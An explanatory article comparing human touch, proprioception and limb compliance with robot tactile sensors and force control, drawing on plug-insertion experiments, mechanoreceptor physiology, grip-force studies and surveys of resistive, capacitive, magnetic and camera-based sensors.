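# Human and robot touch, body sense and compliance, and what the gap means for deploying general-purpose robots

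## What the comparison between human and robot bodies involves

People and robots do physical work with parts that serve the same purposes. Both have sensors (nerve endings or electronic sensors), something that produces force (muscles or motors), a frame that carries the force to an object (bones or a metal or plastic structure), and a controller that turns sensor readings into movement (the nervous system or a computer). The comparison matters a great deal for a general-purpose robot, which is meant to do many different physical jobs without a rebuild for each, but little for a machine that welds the same seam all day. Engineers can arrange the welding machine's surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens.

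The economic question behind the engineering is whether a robot's body limits how much of a job it can do, if software can do most of the thinking the job requires.

*Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult* (Khamis, 2023) describes the human body as an imprecise machine that performs very precise tasks because the brain uses rich sensing to correct inexact muscles. Robot designers have mostly relied instead on exact motors and tight joints, with little sense of touch. Khamis co-founded a company that makes touch sensors and so has a commercial interest in this view.

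### A plug and a socket behind a cabinet

A person plugging something into a wall socket behind a cabinet cannot see the socket, so they guide their arm largely by proprioception, the sense of the position, movement and force of one's own limbs. A robot gets the same information from encoders, which measure joint angles, and from motor currents and force or torque sensors.

Then the pins touch the wall plate. The fingers are on the plastic body of the plug, but the impact travels through the plug and deforms the skin. Several kinds of nerve ending, called mechanoreceptors, respond. Detecting contact at the surface of the body is called tactile sensing, and it covers pressure, slip, texture, vibration and shear, which is force directed along the skin instead of into it. Shear reveals a misaligned plug, because a pin that lands beside its hole stops while the hand keeps moving, so the plug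 tilts and drags the fingertip skin sideways.

The person does not now calculate the error. The hand goes a little slack sideways, and the edge of the hole steers the pin in. How far a limb gives under a force is its compliance, the inverse of stiffness. Impedance is the fuller measure, the force with which a limb resists an imposed motion:

F = Kx + Bv + Ma

Here x, v and a are the limb's displacement, speed and acceleration when something outside moves it, and K, B and M are the limb's stiffness, damping and inertia. Stiffness dominates when the disturbance is slow, and inertia when it is fast, according to *Using Feedback Control to Reduce Limb Impedance during Forceful Contractions*.

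Once the pins are in line, the person pushes the plug in. The force comes from actuators, the parts that produce movement, which are muscles in a person and usually a motor with a gearbox in a robot. The arm has to push forward while staying soft sideways. Other tools, such as a screwdriver, need the arm to be stiff sideways because they tend to topple under load. People adjust their arm's stiffness by changing posture, tensing opposing muscles together, or altering the sensitivity of their reflexes, as *Use of Self-Selected Postures to Regulate Multi-Joint Stiffness During Unconstrained Tasks* explains.

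Finally, the plug clicks into place. The person feels a jump in resistance and a vibration in the fingers, hears the click, and stops pushing. *Energy exchanges at contact events guide sensorimotor integration* presents experimental evidence that the nervous system relies on such moments, when several senses register the same event, to update its estimate of the situation.

In *VecTile*, Hou, Zhou and Spiers (2026) gave a robot arm much the same job. The arm already held a British three-pin plug in its gripper, and the cameras had only a partial view. The researchers first recorded 84 insertions by teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, in this case with a game controller. In half of the recordings, the first attempt failed and the operator succeeded after small adjustments. The researchers used these recordings to train a policy, the learned program that turns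 sensor readings into motor commands.

In the successful runs, the robot went through stages much like those a person goes through. The long earth pin touched first and made the plug pivot, which produced a twisting pattern of shear at the fingertips. The robot made small movements until that pin entered its hole, then used the uneven load on its two fingers to straighten the plug. Shear fell as the plug slid in. When the plug was fully inserted, shear built up against the direction of the push, and the robot stopped.

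| What the policy received | Successes in 25 trials | Success on first attempt | Recovery after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 12 (48%) | 5 | 7 of 20 |
| Cameras and pressure | 16 (64%) | 2 | 14 of 23 |
| Cameras, pressure and shear | 22 (88%) | 4 | 18 of 21 |

Touch helped only with the corrections made after the first attempt. With 25 trials per condition, the difference between 48% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 48% and 64% could be chance. *OpenTac* (2026), from a second group, reports a similar result with a different sensor, with 70% success at plug insertion using three-directional touch and 54% without touch. Its pressure maps looked nearly identical whether the plug was in the air or in the socket, which is why shear matters so much for this task.

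The operator's sense of touch also affects what a robot learns. *PACE* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a teleoperation device that can push back on the operator's hand when the robot meets resistance. With that force switched on, the same operator, using the same device for the same task, gave more consistent demonstrations and responded naturally to contact.

Dexterity, the ability to grasp, reorient and use varied objects with controlled force, requires more than this. The person behind the cabinet also picked up the plug and turned it the right way round, and could have done the same with a key or a light bulb.

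### The control loop

Every stage of the task runs on the same cycle, called a control loop. Sensors take a reading, the controller compares it with the goal and picks a correction, the actuators carry it out, and the result changes the next reading. The loop's performance depends on delay, noise and stiffness, and improving one tends to worsen another.

Human feedback loops are slow. A fast correction that passes through the cortex takes about 50 milliseconds, and *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* attributes most of that to travel time, roughly 20 milliseconds up to the brain and 20 back. Corrections that depend on sight take longer, with a visual delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds according to *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage*.

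Robot wiring carries signals faster than nerves do, but robots often lose that advantage in the "decide" step. The touch sensor that Hou and colleagues built lags the true force by about 25 milliseconds, while their policy issues a command only every 100 milliseconds. Many policies also produce a batch of future movements, called an action chunk, all at once. Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2026) point out in *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* that the robot then cannot react to anything new until the next batch.

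A simple model shows how delay can make a robot's force control unstable. Suppose a robot finger presses on a surface of stiffness K and, once per cycle, moves by g millimetres for every newton of error in the force. Each move changes the force by gK times the error, so each cycle multiplies the error by 1 − gK. If gK is 0.5, the error halves every cycle. On a surface five times as stiff, gK is 2.5 and the error is multiplied by −1.5, so the finger alternates between pressing too hard and too lightly, and the error grows by half each cycle. The loop is stable only if gK is below 2. If each reading arrives one cycle late, that limit drops to 1.

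Real force controllers fail this way. *Identification of Compliant Contact Parameters and Admittance Force Modulation* (2020) states that settings suited to a soft surface can cause violent oscillation on a stiff one, while those for a stiff surface perform poorly on a soft one. Lowering g reduces the risk of oscillation, but the robot then corrects slowly.

Noise, the random error in each reading, makes this tradeoff worse. A controller with a high g turns noise into jitter. Averaging sixteen readings cuts the noise to a quarter, but Hou and colleagues' sensor takes 343 readings a second, so collecting sixteen takes about 47 milliseconds, nearly as long as the whole human loop.

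A stiffer arm holds its position better under load, but it presses harder on an obstacle when it is off target. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre that is 2 millimetres off target presses on the obstacle with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. At 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the same error produces 1 newton. But a load of 5 newtons moves the stiff arm by half a millimetre and the soft one by 10 millimetres. Agility Robotics' *All Research & Analysis* lists a version of this trade-off among the company's open hardware problems: how to build arms that swing freely as the robot walks and can still lift heavy things.

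Compliant material avoids part of the delay problem because a spring responds the instant something pushes it. Reynaga and Azizi (2026), in *Mechanical control*, review how animals use springy muscle and tendon in this way when nerves, with delays of 10 to 500 milliseconds, are too slow. This springiness probably doesn't fully explain human skill. *Beyond Muscles Stiffness* argues that very fast corrections also depend on the brain's estimate of where the limb is now, which it has to make from information that is already out of date.

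A robot can get its compliance from software or from hardware. Software compliance makes the motors imitate a spring, so delay in the control loop affects the response. Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015), in *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, found that delay in damping feedback threatens stability far more than delay in stiffness feedback. They therefore ran the damping loop close to the motor and left stiffness control to the slower central computer.

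Changing the hardware can be the simpler fix. *Switching control for tracking of a hybrid position-force trajectory* (2015) analyzes an arm that hits a stiff surface at speed, bounces repeatedly and never holds the intended force. Raising the damping setting from 5 to 9,000 stopped the bouncing in the calculation, but a real machine probably can't reach that value, so the paper proposed a compliant wrist. Some robots go further and place a spring between motor and limb.

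A compliant arm still has to yield by the right amount and in the right direction. In *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly under Uncertainties via Compliant and Interactive Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025), a compliant arm inserted pegs without visual feedback and rarely failed. It failed when contact forced the gripper open, friction dragged the peg out of the touch sensor's range, or the arm did not yield as the model of the arm predicted.

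### Four questions about a sensor

The claim that human bodies are far ahead of robot bodies should be tested one measure at a time, because a robot part can do well on one measure and badly on another. With sensors, people often conflate four things: how fine a detail a single sensor can detect, how much of the body the sensors cover, whether the controller uses their signals, and whether they survive years of work.

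Fineness is the easiest property to measure, but it is also the easiest to overrate, because some tasks need little of it. Hou and colleagues' sensor was good enough for the plug, although its sixteen measuring points are a centimetre apart and its typical error in pressing force is 0.39 newtons, the weight of about 40 grams. Xiang and colleagues note that even a very imprecise reading of the direction of contact force can guide a peg into a hole. Other methods need more detail. *Touch2Insert* (2026) reconstructs the outlines of a connector and its socket from high-resolution touch images, and it achieved 86.7% success from a single contact, with no training on the task.

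Robots also differ from people in how much of the body can sense touch. The person behind the cabinet notices when a forearm scrapes the wall or an elbow leans on a cable. A robot with excellent touch sensors in its fingertips but a bare metal arm has no tactile sensing along that arm. The finest robot touch sensors use a small camera to film a soft pad from the inside. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* that enlarging these sensors spreads the same number of pixels over a bigger surface, which gives a coarser picture, while adding cameras means more wiring and calibration. Maiolino, who has built artificial skin, writes in *The science of human touch* that engineers can sometimes mimic touch at the scale of a fingertip, but that doing so for a whole soft body is far harder.

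A good touch signal helps only if it changes what the robot does. Xiang and colleagues found wide agreement in the literature that just adding touch to a policy's inputs often brings no improvement. One reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that cameras supply information throughout a task while touch does so only in brief moments, so the policy can learn to rely on visual shortcuts and not use touch. They recommend removing, delaying or replacing the touch signal to see whether the robot's behavior changes.

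Chen and colleagues measured how much a robot's success depends on the way it uses touch. They compared policies trained on the same demonstrations, with 30 trials on each of five jobs: inserting a key, two kinds of plug, a USB connector and a network cable. Policies with cameras alone averaged 10% to 19% success. Adding touch as another input raised that to between 39% and 46%. Their design, which reached 90.7%, uses a smoothed touch signal to tell cautious probing from steady insertion, and sudden changes in the signal to correct the next quarter of a second of movement. Without the sudden-change correction, success fell to 66.7%. The network cable shows why a controller needs both the smoothed signal and the sudden changes, because its springy latch resists on the way in, so a rising force can mean normal progress or a jam.

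Durability has the least evidence. A touch sensor's soft surface must withstand pressing, scraping and tearing that a mounted camera does not face. Zhou and colleagues describe how wear invalidates the calibration without warning, so the sensor keeps producing wrong readings. Xiang and colleagues argue that repeatability, durability and low delay now deserve more attention than richer signals. Hou and colleagues saw no visible damage to their sensors, but they had not yet measured drift or long-term wear. Their plug experiment consisted of 84 demonstrations and 75 test runs. At one insertion a minute, that is less than three hours of work, while a 2,000-hour working year would contain 120,000 insertions.

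## How human skin detects pressure, slip and vibration

The hairless skin on the palm side of the hand contains four classes of mechanoreceptor. Most of what scientists know about them in people comes from microneurography, in which a researcher pushes a fine tungsten electrode through an awake volunteer's skin and into a nerve until it picks up the impulses of a single fibre. The researcher then presses, stretches and vibrates the hand to find out what makes that fibre fire.

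Johansson and Vallbo (1983), in *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand*, sort the fibres by adaptation and receptive field. When a probe presses into the skin and stays there, a fast-adapting fibre fires only while the probe is moving in or out, whereas a slowly adapting fibre keeps firing as long as the pressure lasts. A fibre's receptive field is the patch of skin where a touch makes it fire. Type I fibres have small fields with sharp borders, and type II fibres have large fields with vague ones.

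That gives four classes, each of which probably ends in a different structure in the skin, although the evidence in people is indirect. The average field sizes below come from *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020), a review of nerve counts and recordings.

| Nerve ending | Type and adaptation | What makes it fire | Average field | Most sensitive range | Main use in handling objects |
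|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | I, slow | Pressure, especially from edges and curves | 11 mm² | Below about 5 Hz | Shape of the object, steady force |
| Meissner | I, fast | Movement of the skin | 13 mm² | About 5–50 Hz | First contact, slip, release |
| Pacinian | II, fast | Vibration and sudden jolts | 101 mm² | About 40–400 Hz | Events at the far end of a held object |
| Ruffini | II, slow | Stretching of the skin | 59 mm² | Steady or slow stretch | Direction of shear, finger position |

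The frequency ranges (in hertz, or cycles per second) apply only to faint vibrations. A strong vibration excites several classes at once.

Merkel endings lie at the base of the skin's outer layer. Johansson and Vallbo describe pressing a flat cylinder, 6 mm across, into the skin above a nerve fibre with these endings. The fibre fired more strongly when the cylinder's edge crossed its receptive field than when the flat face covered the whole field. The skin therefore exaggerates edges before any signal reaches the brain. The firing rate of Merkel fibres also rises in proportion to how far an object dents the skin, up to at least 1.5 mm, while the response of Meissner fibres starts to level off at about 0.1 mm.

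Meissner endings sit slightly higher, just beneath the outer layer, inside a capsule that cushions them against steady pressure. A constant grip barely affects them, so a tiny slip stands out. They are also about four times as sensitive to skin movement as Merkel endings. *Meissner corpuscles and their spatially intermingled afferents underlie gentle touch perception* (Neubarth, Emanuel and Liu, 2020) reports that mice bred without Meissner endings could not feel the gentlest touches that normal mice feel and had worse fine motor control.

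A Pacinian ending lies deeper and has as many as 70 layers around a single nerve tip, like a small onion. The layers block slow changes in pressure and let fast ones through. A Pacinian fibre typically responds to the tap of a pencil anywhere on a finger or across much of the palm.

Ruffini endings are spindle-shaped and anchored at both ends by collagen strands, so stretching the skin pulls on them. A fibre's firing rate can rise or fall depending on the direction of stretch, which makes these endings well suited to detecting shear. They are the least understood class, because some fibres that behave this way may not end in Ruffini structures. Nearly all fibres in this class (94%) respond when the finger joints move, so they contribute to proprioception alongside the receptors in muscles and tendons.

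### How many touch fibres a hand has

In 1979, Johansson and Vallbo estimated that about 17,000 touch fibres serve the palm side of each hand. Corniani and Saal still use that figure and divide it as follows.

| Nerve ending | Share of fibres | Fibres per hand | Per cm² at the fingertip | Per cm² in the palm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meissner | 43% | 7,310 | 141 | 25 |
| Merkel | 25% | 4,250 | 70 | 10 |
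| Ruffini | 19% | 3,230 | about 12 | about 12 |
| Pacinian | 13% | about 2,200 | about 25 | about 10 |

Later anatomical counts support the total reasonably well. Anatomists have counted 2,100 to 4,800 insulated nerve fibres entering a finger and 1,900 to 2,600 reaching its tip, but many of these carry other signals, such as pain. Researchers have estimated that 45% of the fibres at the wrist carry touch. If the same proportion applies in the finger, a whole finger has roughly 1,000 to 2,200 touch fibres and a fingertip 800 to 1,200. The 1979 estimates for the index finger were 1,000 at the tip, which is within the calculated range, and 2,500 in the whole finger, which is slightly above it. Corniani and Saal consider this remarkably good agreement.

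The Pacinian count is much less certain. One dissection found 178 Pacinian endings in half of a fetal index finger, in line with the 1979 estimate, but dissections of elderly people's hands found only about 300 in the whole hand. Nobody has published a count from young adults, so the loss could happen in early childhood or much later. Corniani and Saal accept that the true number of Pacinian fibres could be half their figure or less. Even with only 300, the hand would have about 15,000 touch fibres in total.

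The human body has an estimated 230,000 touch fibres, with a plausible range of 200,000 to 270,000. The palm sides of the two hands make up about 2.5% of the skin but contain about 15% of the fibres. Density is 241 fibres per square centimetre at the fingertips, 13 on the arms and 9 on the trunk, and no large area of skin is without them. The figures for hairy skin are less certain than those for the hand, because researchers have made very few recordings from single fibres on the trunk. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* found that sensitivity to vibration differs markedly between parts of the lower back, and no existing count of nerve endings can explain the difference.

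Human touch sensors also wear out. People lose 5% to 8% of their touch fibres per decade from their twenties onward, leaving about 160,000 after the age of 80. The endings decline faster. Between young adulthood and old age, the density of Meissner endings in the fingertip falls more than threefold, and that of Merkel cells more than fivefold.

### Vibration

The faintest vibration a person can feel depends heavily on its frequency. *A common computational principle for vibrotactile pitch perception in mouse and human* describes the standard curve of detection threshold against frequency as V-shaped, with the greatest sensitivity near 240 Hz. The table gives thresholds at some lower frequencies, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The measurements at 6 and 200 Hz come from *Tactile sensory channels over-ruled by frequency decoding system*, and those at 10 and 125 Hz from *Water-Induced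 Finger Wrinkles Do Not Affect Touch Acuity or Dexterity*.

| Frequency | Smallest vibration felt | How the vibration reached the skin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Hz | 28 µm | Directly on a finger, six people |
| 10 Hz | 6.2 µm | Directly on the index fingertip, 20 people |
| 20 Hz | 5.6 µm | Through a held object |
| 125 Hz | 0.82 µm | Directly on the index fingertip, 20 people |
| 150 Hz | 0.03 µm | Through a held object |
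| 200 Hz | 0.7 µm | Directly on a finger, six people |

The rows do not form a single curve because the experiments shook the skin in different ways. The hand is far more sensitive when it grips a large object that vibrates along the skin than when something vibrates into the skin. Some people who grip a vibrating rod can feel movements of 0.01 µm. The smallest displacement a person can feel near 200 Hz therefore ranges from 0.01 µm to most of a micrometre, depending on the contact.

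The detection threshold falls steeply with frequency because of the layers of the Pacinian ending. A sinusoidal vibration with amplitude A and frequency f has a peak jerk, or rate of change of acceleration, of (2πf)³A. If the ending fired whenever jerk passed a fixed level, the smallest detectable amplitude would be inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency. For held objects, the threshold falls 187-fold as the frequency rises 7.5-fold, from 20 to 150 Hz. This is a power of about 2.6, close enough to 3 that the ending behaves much like a jerk detector.

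This matters for manual work because hands constantly make large, slow movements. Under the cube law, a threshold of 5.6 µm at 20 Hz becomes 5.6 mm at 2 Hz. If the law holds at 2 Hz, someone can move a hand back and forth by about a centimetre twice a second without triggering receptors that respond to nanometre-sized vibrations at higher frequencies.

People can feel very small movements if the movements are abrupt, even if they do not repeat quickly. *Tactile sensory channels over-ruled by frequency decoding system* compared smooth vibration with short, sharp pulses. At 200 pulses a second, people could feel movements of 0.7 µm, the same as for smooth vibration. At six pulses a second, they could feel movements of 1.3 µm, but smooth vibration at that rate had to reach 28 µm. Meissner fibres need movements of at least about 10 µm, so Pacinian fibres must have detected the sharp pulses. A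 plug clicking into its socket produces a single abrupt movement of this kind.

Pacinian receptors also let a person feel what the tip of a tool is touching. When someone pushes a shovel into sand, the grains knock against the blade, and the stiff handle carries the vibration up to the hand. The receptors' layers filter out the strong but slowly changing pressure of the grip and let the vibration through. With practice, the person feels the sand at the blade as if their fingers were there. Hundreds of Pacinian fibres throughout the hand can respond when a held object touches something. Each fibre fires too irregularly to follow a complicated vibration, but their combined firing reproduces it accurately. The fibres provide little information about where on the hand the vibration arrived, but this hardly matters when the whole handle is shaking.

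### Surface wrinkles ten nanometres high

*Feeling Small* (Skedung, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2013) tested how small a surface pattern people can feel when they can move their fingers freely. The researchers strained a material until its surface wrinkled, then used it as a template to make 16 surfaces with the same chemistry. The wrinkles had amplitudes of 7 nanometres to 4.5 micrometres and were 300 nanometres to 90 micrometres apart. Participants felt these surfaces and two smooth ones in pairs, and rated how similar the surfaces in each pair were.

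The researchers then used the ratings to map the surfaces, placing similar-feeling ones close together. The map's two dimensions matched the friction between finger and surface and the spacing of the wrinkles. Participants could distinguish wrinkles with amplitudes as small as about 10 nanometres. KTH's *Potential for touch screens found at your fingertips*, a statement from the Swedish university where some of the researchers worked, gives 13 nanometres for the shallowest pattern that people could tell from a smooth surface.

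*Biometric‐Tuned E‐Skin Sensor with Real Fingerprints Provides Insights on Tactile Perception* states that fingertips can differentiate patterns with ridges only 760 nanometres apart. This figure is not the skin's spatial resolution, because no one feels such ridges individually. A finger sliding at speed v over ridges a distance d apart vibrates at a frequency of v/d. At 20 mm per second, ridges 90 µm apart produce 222 Hz, close to the best frequency for human touch. At the same speed, ridges 760 nanometres apart produce about 26,000 Hz, far beyond the range of any touch receptor, so people are more likely to tell such fine patterns apart by noticing that one surface is slightly more slippery than another.

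A robot sensor that cannot detect a 10-nanometre bump may therefore still distinguish the same surfaces if it slides across them and measures friction accurately.

### How fine a shape a fingertip can resolve

The traditional test of spatial acuity is two-point discrimination, in which an examiner presses two points against the skin and finds the smallest gap at which the person feels two points instead of one. Mancini, Bauleo and colleagues (2014) found in *Whole-Body Mapping of Spatial Acuity for Pain and Touch* that the fingertip had the best spatial acuity of all the areas they tested. The smallest gap people can feel there is usually a few millimetres.

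Other tests give smaller numbers. In one, a person feels a grating of parallel grooves and reports which way they run. The 38 participants in *Water-Induced Finger Wrinkles Do Not Affect Touch Acuity or Dexterity* needed grooves about 1.3 mm wide. This is close to the distance Johansson and Vallbo calculate between the centres of neighbouring Merkel fibres' fields at the fingertip, if the fibres are evenly spread. In the palm, the distance is 3.8 mm. For Meissner fibres, the distances are 0.9 mm at the fingertip and 2.2 mm in the palm. Corniani and Saal found that two-point thresholds across the body closely follow the spacing of Merkel fibres, with a correlation of 0.93.

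Each type I fibre branches under the skin and connects to many endings, so the gap between fibres need not limit how fine a detail the skin can detect. Using a probe 0.4 mm wide, Johansson and Vallbo's group found that a single Meissner fibre has 12 to 17 especially sensitive spots in its field, and a Merkel fibre has 4 to 7.

Jarocka, Pruszynski and Johansson (2020), in *Human first-order tactile neurons can resolve spatial details*, measured how fine those spots are by moving raised dots across the fingertip while recording from individual fibres. On average, fibres of both types could resolve detail about 0.4 mm apart, the width of one fingerprint ridge. The researchers concluded that each sensitive spot responds to what happens on a single ridge. The pattern of spots stayed much the same when they repeated the test or changed the speed, but changing the direction of movement shifted some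 spots relative to others because friction dragged the skin a different way.

The receptive fields of about 20 Meissner fibres overlap at any point on the fingertip, and each field has its own scattering of sensitive spots. A dot on one ridge might excite fibres A and B, while the same dot on the next ridge excites B and C. The combination of active fibres therefore indicates the dot's position more precisely than any single fibre could. Corniani and Saal estimate that each palm has around 150,000 sensitive spots, roughly nine for every fibre.

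Two-point discrimination uses little of this information. The points press without sliding, and Merkel fibres are at least ten times more sensitive to changing pressure than to constant pressure. The person must also judge whether there are one or two points, a skill that improves with practice. People who can slide a finger over a surface can distinguish patterns of dots or ridges whose spacing differs by only 2%.

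Jarocka and colleagues' recordings show what information leaves the fingertip, but they do not prove that people can consciously perceive detail on a single ridge. *Sub-surface deformation of individual fingerprint ridges during tactile interactions* notes that acuity varies between people with the spacing of their ridges, which is some indirect evidence that ridges matter to perception. A robot designer who uses the two-point threshold as the human standard will still set that standard too low, probably by several times.

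### How people avoid dropping things

In *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control* (1984), Johansson and Westling studied how people decide how hard to grip. Nine volunteers, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, picked up a small object between thumb and index finger, lifted it about 2 cm, held it for ten seconds and put it down. The object usually weighed 400 grams. It contained sensors for grip force, lifting force and vibration, and the volunteers held it by a replaceable disc on each side. Between lifts, the researchers switched the discs among sandpaper, suede and silk in an unpredictable order, and the light was too dim for the volunteers to see which one they were about to touch.

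The minimum grip depends on friction. Each finger supports half of the load L, and friction can hold at most μG on each side, where G is the grip force and μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and surface. The object therefore stays in the hand only if

G ≥ L / 2μ

A 400-gram object weighs 3.9 newtons, so it needs a grip of at least 2 newtons if the coefficient of friction (μ) is 1, and 3.9 newtons if μ is 0.5. To find the actual minimum grip for each person and surface, the researchers had the volunteers slowly open their fingers until the object fell.

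In each lift, the volunteers first squeezed for about 0.08 seconds after both fingers made contact, without lifting much. Then grip and lifting force rose together until the object left the table. On slippery surfaces, grip rose faster relative to lifting force, so it stayed slightly above the minimum needed to prevent slipping. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* puts this extra grip, called the safety margin, at 10% to 20% of that minimum, and other estimates go up to 40%.

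The resulting grip forces can be very small. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, people held a 200-gram object with 2.68 newtons when its surface was rayon and 1.37 newtons when it was sandpaper. They held a 6-gram object with only 0.18 newtons for rayon and 0.13 newtons for sandpaper, both less than half the typical error of the touch sensor in Hou and colleagues' plug experiment.

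Johansson and Westling found that friction began to affect the balance of forces about 0.1 seconds after the fingers gripped the object. Later in the lift, the vibration sensor sometimes picked up a slight slip, and the volunteers tightened their grip 0.06 to 0.08 seconds after it started. That is close to the shortest time a correction through the cortex can take, and the researchers concluded that the response is highly automatic. The volunteers then kept the tighter grip, which suggests that they remembered the new setting instead of continually working it out again. Numbing the fingers impaired this adjustment to friction.

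Even a delay of 0.07 seconds would be too long if the fingers lost their hold completely, because an object in free fall drops 24 mm in that time. The safety margin helps prevent this, and so does prediction. A person cannot feel an object's weight until it leaves the table, so they have to set their lifting force in advance. If they expect 800 grams and the object weighs 200, Pacinian fibres signal lift-off earlier than expected. The correction starts about 100 milliseconds later, when the object has already risen too far.

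Sandpaper, suede and silk also feel different, so the volunteers might have recognized the material and recalled how hard to grip it. Johansson and Westling checked this by having people wash and dry their hands, which removed sweat and made the same surface more slippery. People gripped harder, so they were responding to friction. The test did not show whether the response at 0.1 seconds depended partly on texture.

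Delhaye, Schiltz and colleagues (2024), in *Fast grip force adaptation to friction relies on localized fingerpad strains*, removed texture from the experiment. They gave 18 people an object with smooth glass plates and secretly swapped the plates between sets of five lifts. The two kinds of plate differed in friction by about 21%, and 15 of the participants never noticed a change. Yet on the first lift after a switch to the more slippery plates, participants gripped the object about 19% harder than they had with the other plates. The difference appeared about 300 milliseconds after first contact, three times the delay in the original experiment.

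A camera behind the glass filmed the skin of the index finger. The centre of the contact patch stuck to the plate while the skin around its edge stretched and began to slide. When the plates had become more slippery, this stretching increased about 100 milliseconds before the grip tightened. The stretching therefore provides a warning before the whole object starts to move. Delhaye and colleagues also cite an experiment in which artificially stretching the skin during a lift made people grip harder, so the stretching probably causes the tighter grip.

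People vary a lot in how much they rely on this mechanism. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, only 12 of 20 people adjusted their grip to the surface's friction while lifting. Eleven of the 12 did so before the object left the table, after a median of 363 milliseconds. The other eight people gripped harder from the start, which is safe with a sturdy object but tires the hand and can crush a fragile one.

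## How robots sense touch and where they fall short

A robot touch sensor turns the deformation of a surface into an electrical signal. Engineers mostly do this by measuring a change in resistance or capacitance, tracking magnetic material inside soft rubber, filming a gel pad from behind, or picking up vibration. *Tactile Sensing in Robot Manipulation (2020–2026)* (2026) compares these methods on resolution, area, durability, force range, speed and cost, and finds that none is best on all six. In *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), Zhang and Deng conclude that no type of sensor matches human skin on resolution, speed and force at once.

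### Resistive and capacitive arrays

A resistive array contains a sheet of material that conducts electricity better when squeezed. Electrode strips run in rows on one side and in columns on the other, and each crossing is one sensing point, or taxel (short for "tactile pixel"). The electronics put a voltage on one row at a time and measure the current in each column, so an array with 16 rows and 32 columns needs 48 wires to read 512 taxels. *HiPi* (2026) describes a system with four arrays of this size.

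Sharing wires causes an error called crosstalk. If an object presses on three corners of a rectangle of taxels, current can flow through those three and make the untouched fourth corner look pressed. HiPi combines electronics that reduce crosstalk with a design that other laboratories can build.

Resistive sheets are thin, light, cheap and easy to scale to large areas, but their force readings are less precise than those of some other sensors. *FlexiTac* (2026) offers several versions of a low-cost open-source pad because resolution, durability and simple wiring trade off against one another. A plain sheet measures only how hard something presses. *OpenTac* adds a patterned soft layer that spreads a sideways force unevenly over a small group of taxels, so software can estimate shear.

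Some resistive sensors use a liquid. The BioTac fingertip, which *Tactile Sensing* (2021) calls probably the most successful touch sensor for robot hands, has a conductive fluid under its rubber skin. Pressing on the skin moves the fluid and changes the resistance between electrodes. The BioTac resolves detail of about 2 mm and measures forces from 0.1 to 30 newtons. Another resistive fingertip in the same review measures up to 80 newtons, but raising the maximum load makes such sensors less sensitive to light touch.

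A capacitive sensor has two conductive layers with a soft insulator between them. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it holds per volt, is

C = εA / d

where A is the area of the layers, d is the gap between them and ε is a property of the insulator. Squeezing the gap by a tenth raises the capacitance by about 11%. *SoTa* (2026) describes a capacitive skin with fabric electrodes that covers the palm and every finger segment with 202 sensing elements. It responds to forces from 0.02 newtons, the weight of 2 grams, to 10 newtons.

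Thin, flexible skins have trouble telling a touch from a bend. *Tactus* (2026) describes a knitted capacitive glove whose designers inked the hands of six people to find where skin folds as the hand closes. A sensor that crosses one of these folds gets squeezed and gives the same signal as it would for a real object. Sensors over the hollows of the palm register nothing even under load, because the glove spans the hollows. To avoid false readings, the designers kept sensors out of both places, which reduced the glove's coverage.

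### Magnetic skins

A magnetic skin is a layer of soft rubber that contains magnetic particles but no wires. It sits on top of chips that measure magnetic field in three directions. Pressing the rubber moves the particles closer to the chips, and dragging it moves the particles sideways, so each chip can measure both pressure and shear.

*Tactile Sensing in Robot Manipulation* ranks magnetic sensors first for durability, although they resolve less detail than cameras. It highlights AnySkin, a 2024 design that separates the rubber from the electronics. Users can peel off a worn skin and fit a new one, and a policy trained with the old skin still works. The main weakness of magnetic sensors is interference from motors, magnets and steel objects near the hand, which also change the magnetic field. Without further correction, the chips cannot separate these changes from those caused by touch.

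### Camera-based gel fingertips

The most detailed touch sensors have a small camera behind a soft, clear pad with a reflective coating. GelSight, from a group at MIT, is the best-known design. When an object presses into the pad, the coating takes its shape. Lights of different colours shine on the coating from different sides, so a slope that faces the red light, for example, looks redder in the image.

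In the simplest model, the brightness I of each colour at one point is

I = ρ (n · l)

where ρ is how reflective the coating is, n is the direction the surface faces and l is the direction of the light. Three lights give three equations, which is enough to find ρ and the two angles that define n. Software then adds up the slopes from point to point to get the height of the surface. Other designs, such as the TacTip, film pins or dots on the inside of the skin and measure how far they move.

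Modern gel fingertips resolve finer shapes than human fingertips do. According to *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* in Communications of the ACM, they reconstruct the shape of a contact at a resolution of 30 to 100 micrometres, and the better ones estimate light forces with a typical error of about 0.026 newtons under favourable conditions.

Digit 360 is a camera-based robot fingertip from Meta and several universities. In *Digitizing Touch with an Artificial Multimodal Fingertip*, Lambeta, Wu and colleagues (2024) pressed two tiny prongs into its dome. The camera, which has about 8.3 million taxels (touch-sensing pixels), could still distinguish the prongs when they were 7 micrometres apart. A neural network trained on measured pushes estimated force with a median error of 0.00101 newtons for pressing and 0.00127 newtons for shear. These are the best figures, from the very tip.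 Errors rose by 30% to 40% toward the side, and in simulation the finest resolvable detail near the base was 22 micrometres.

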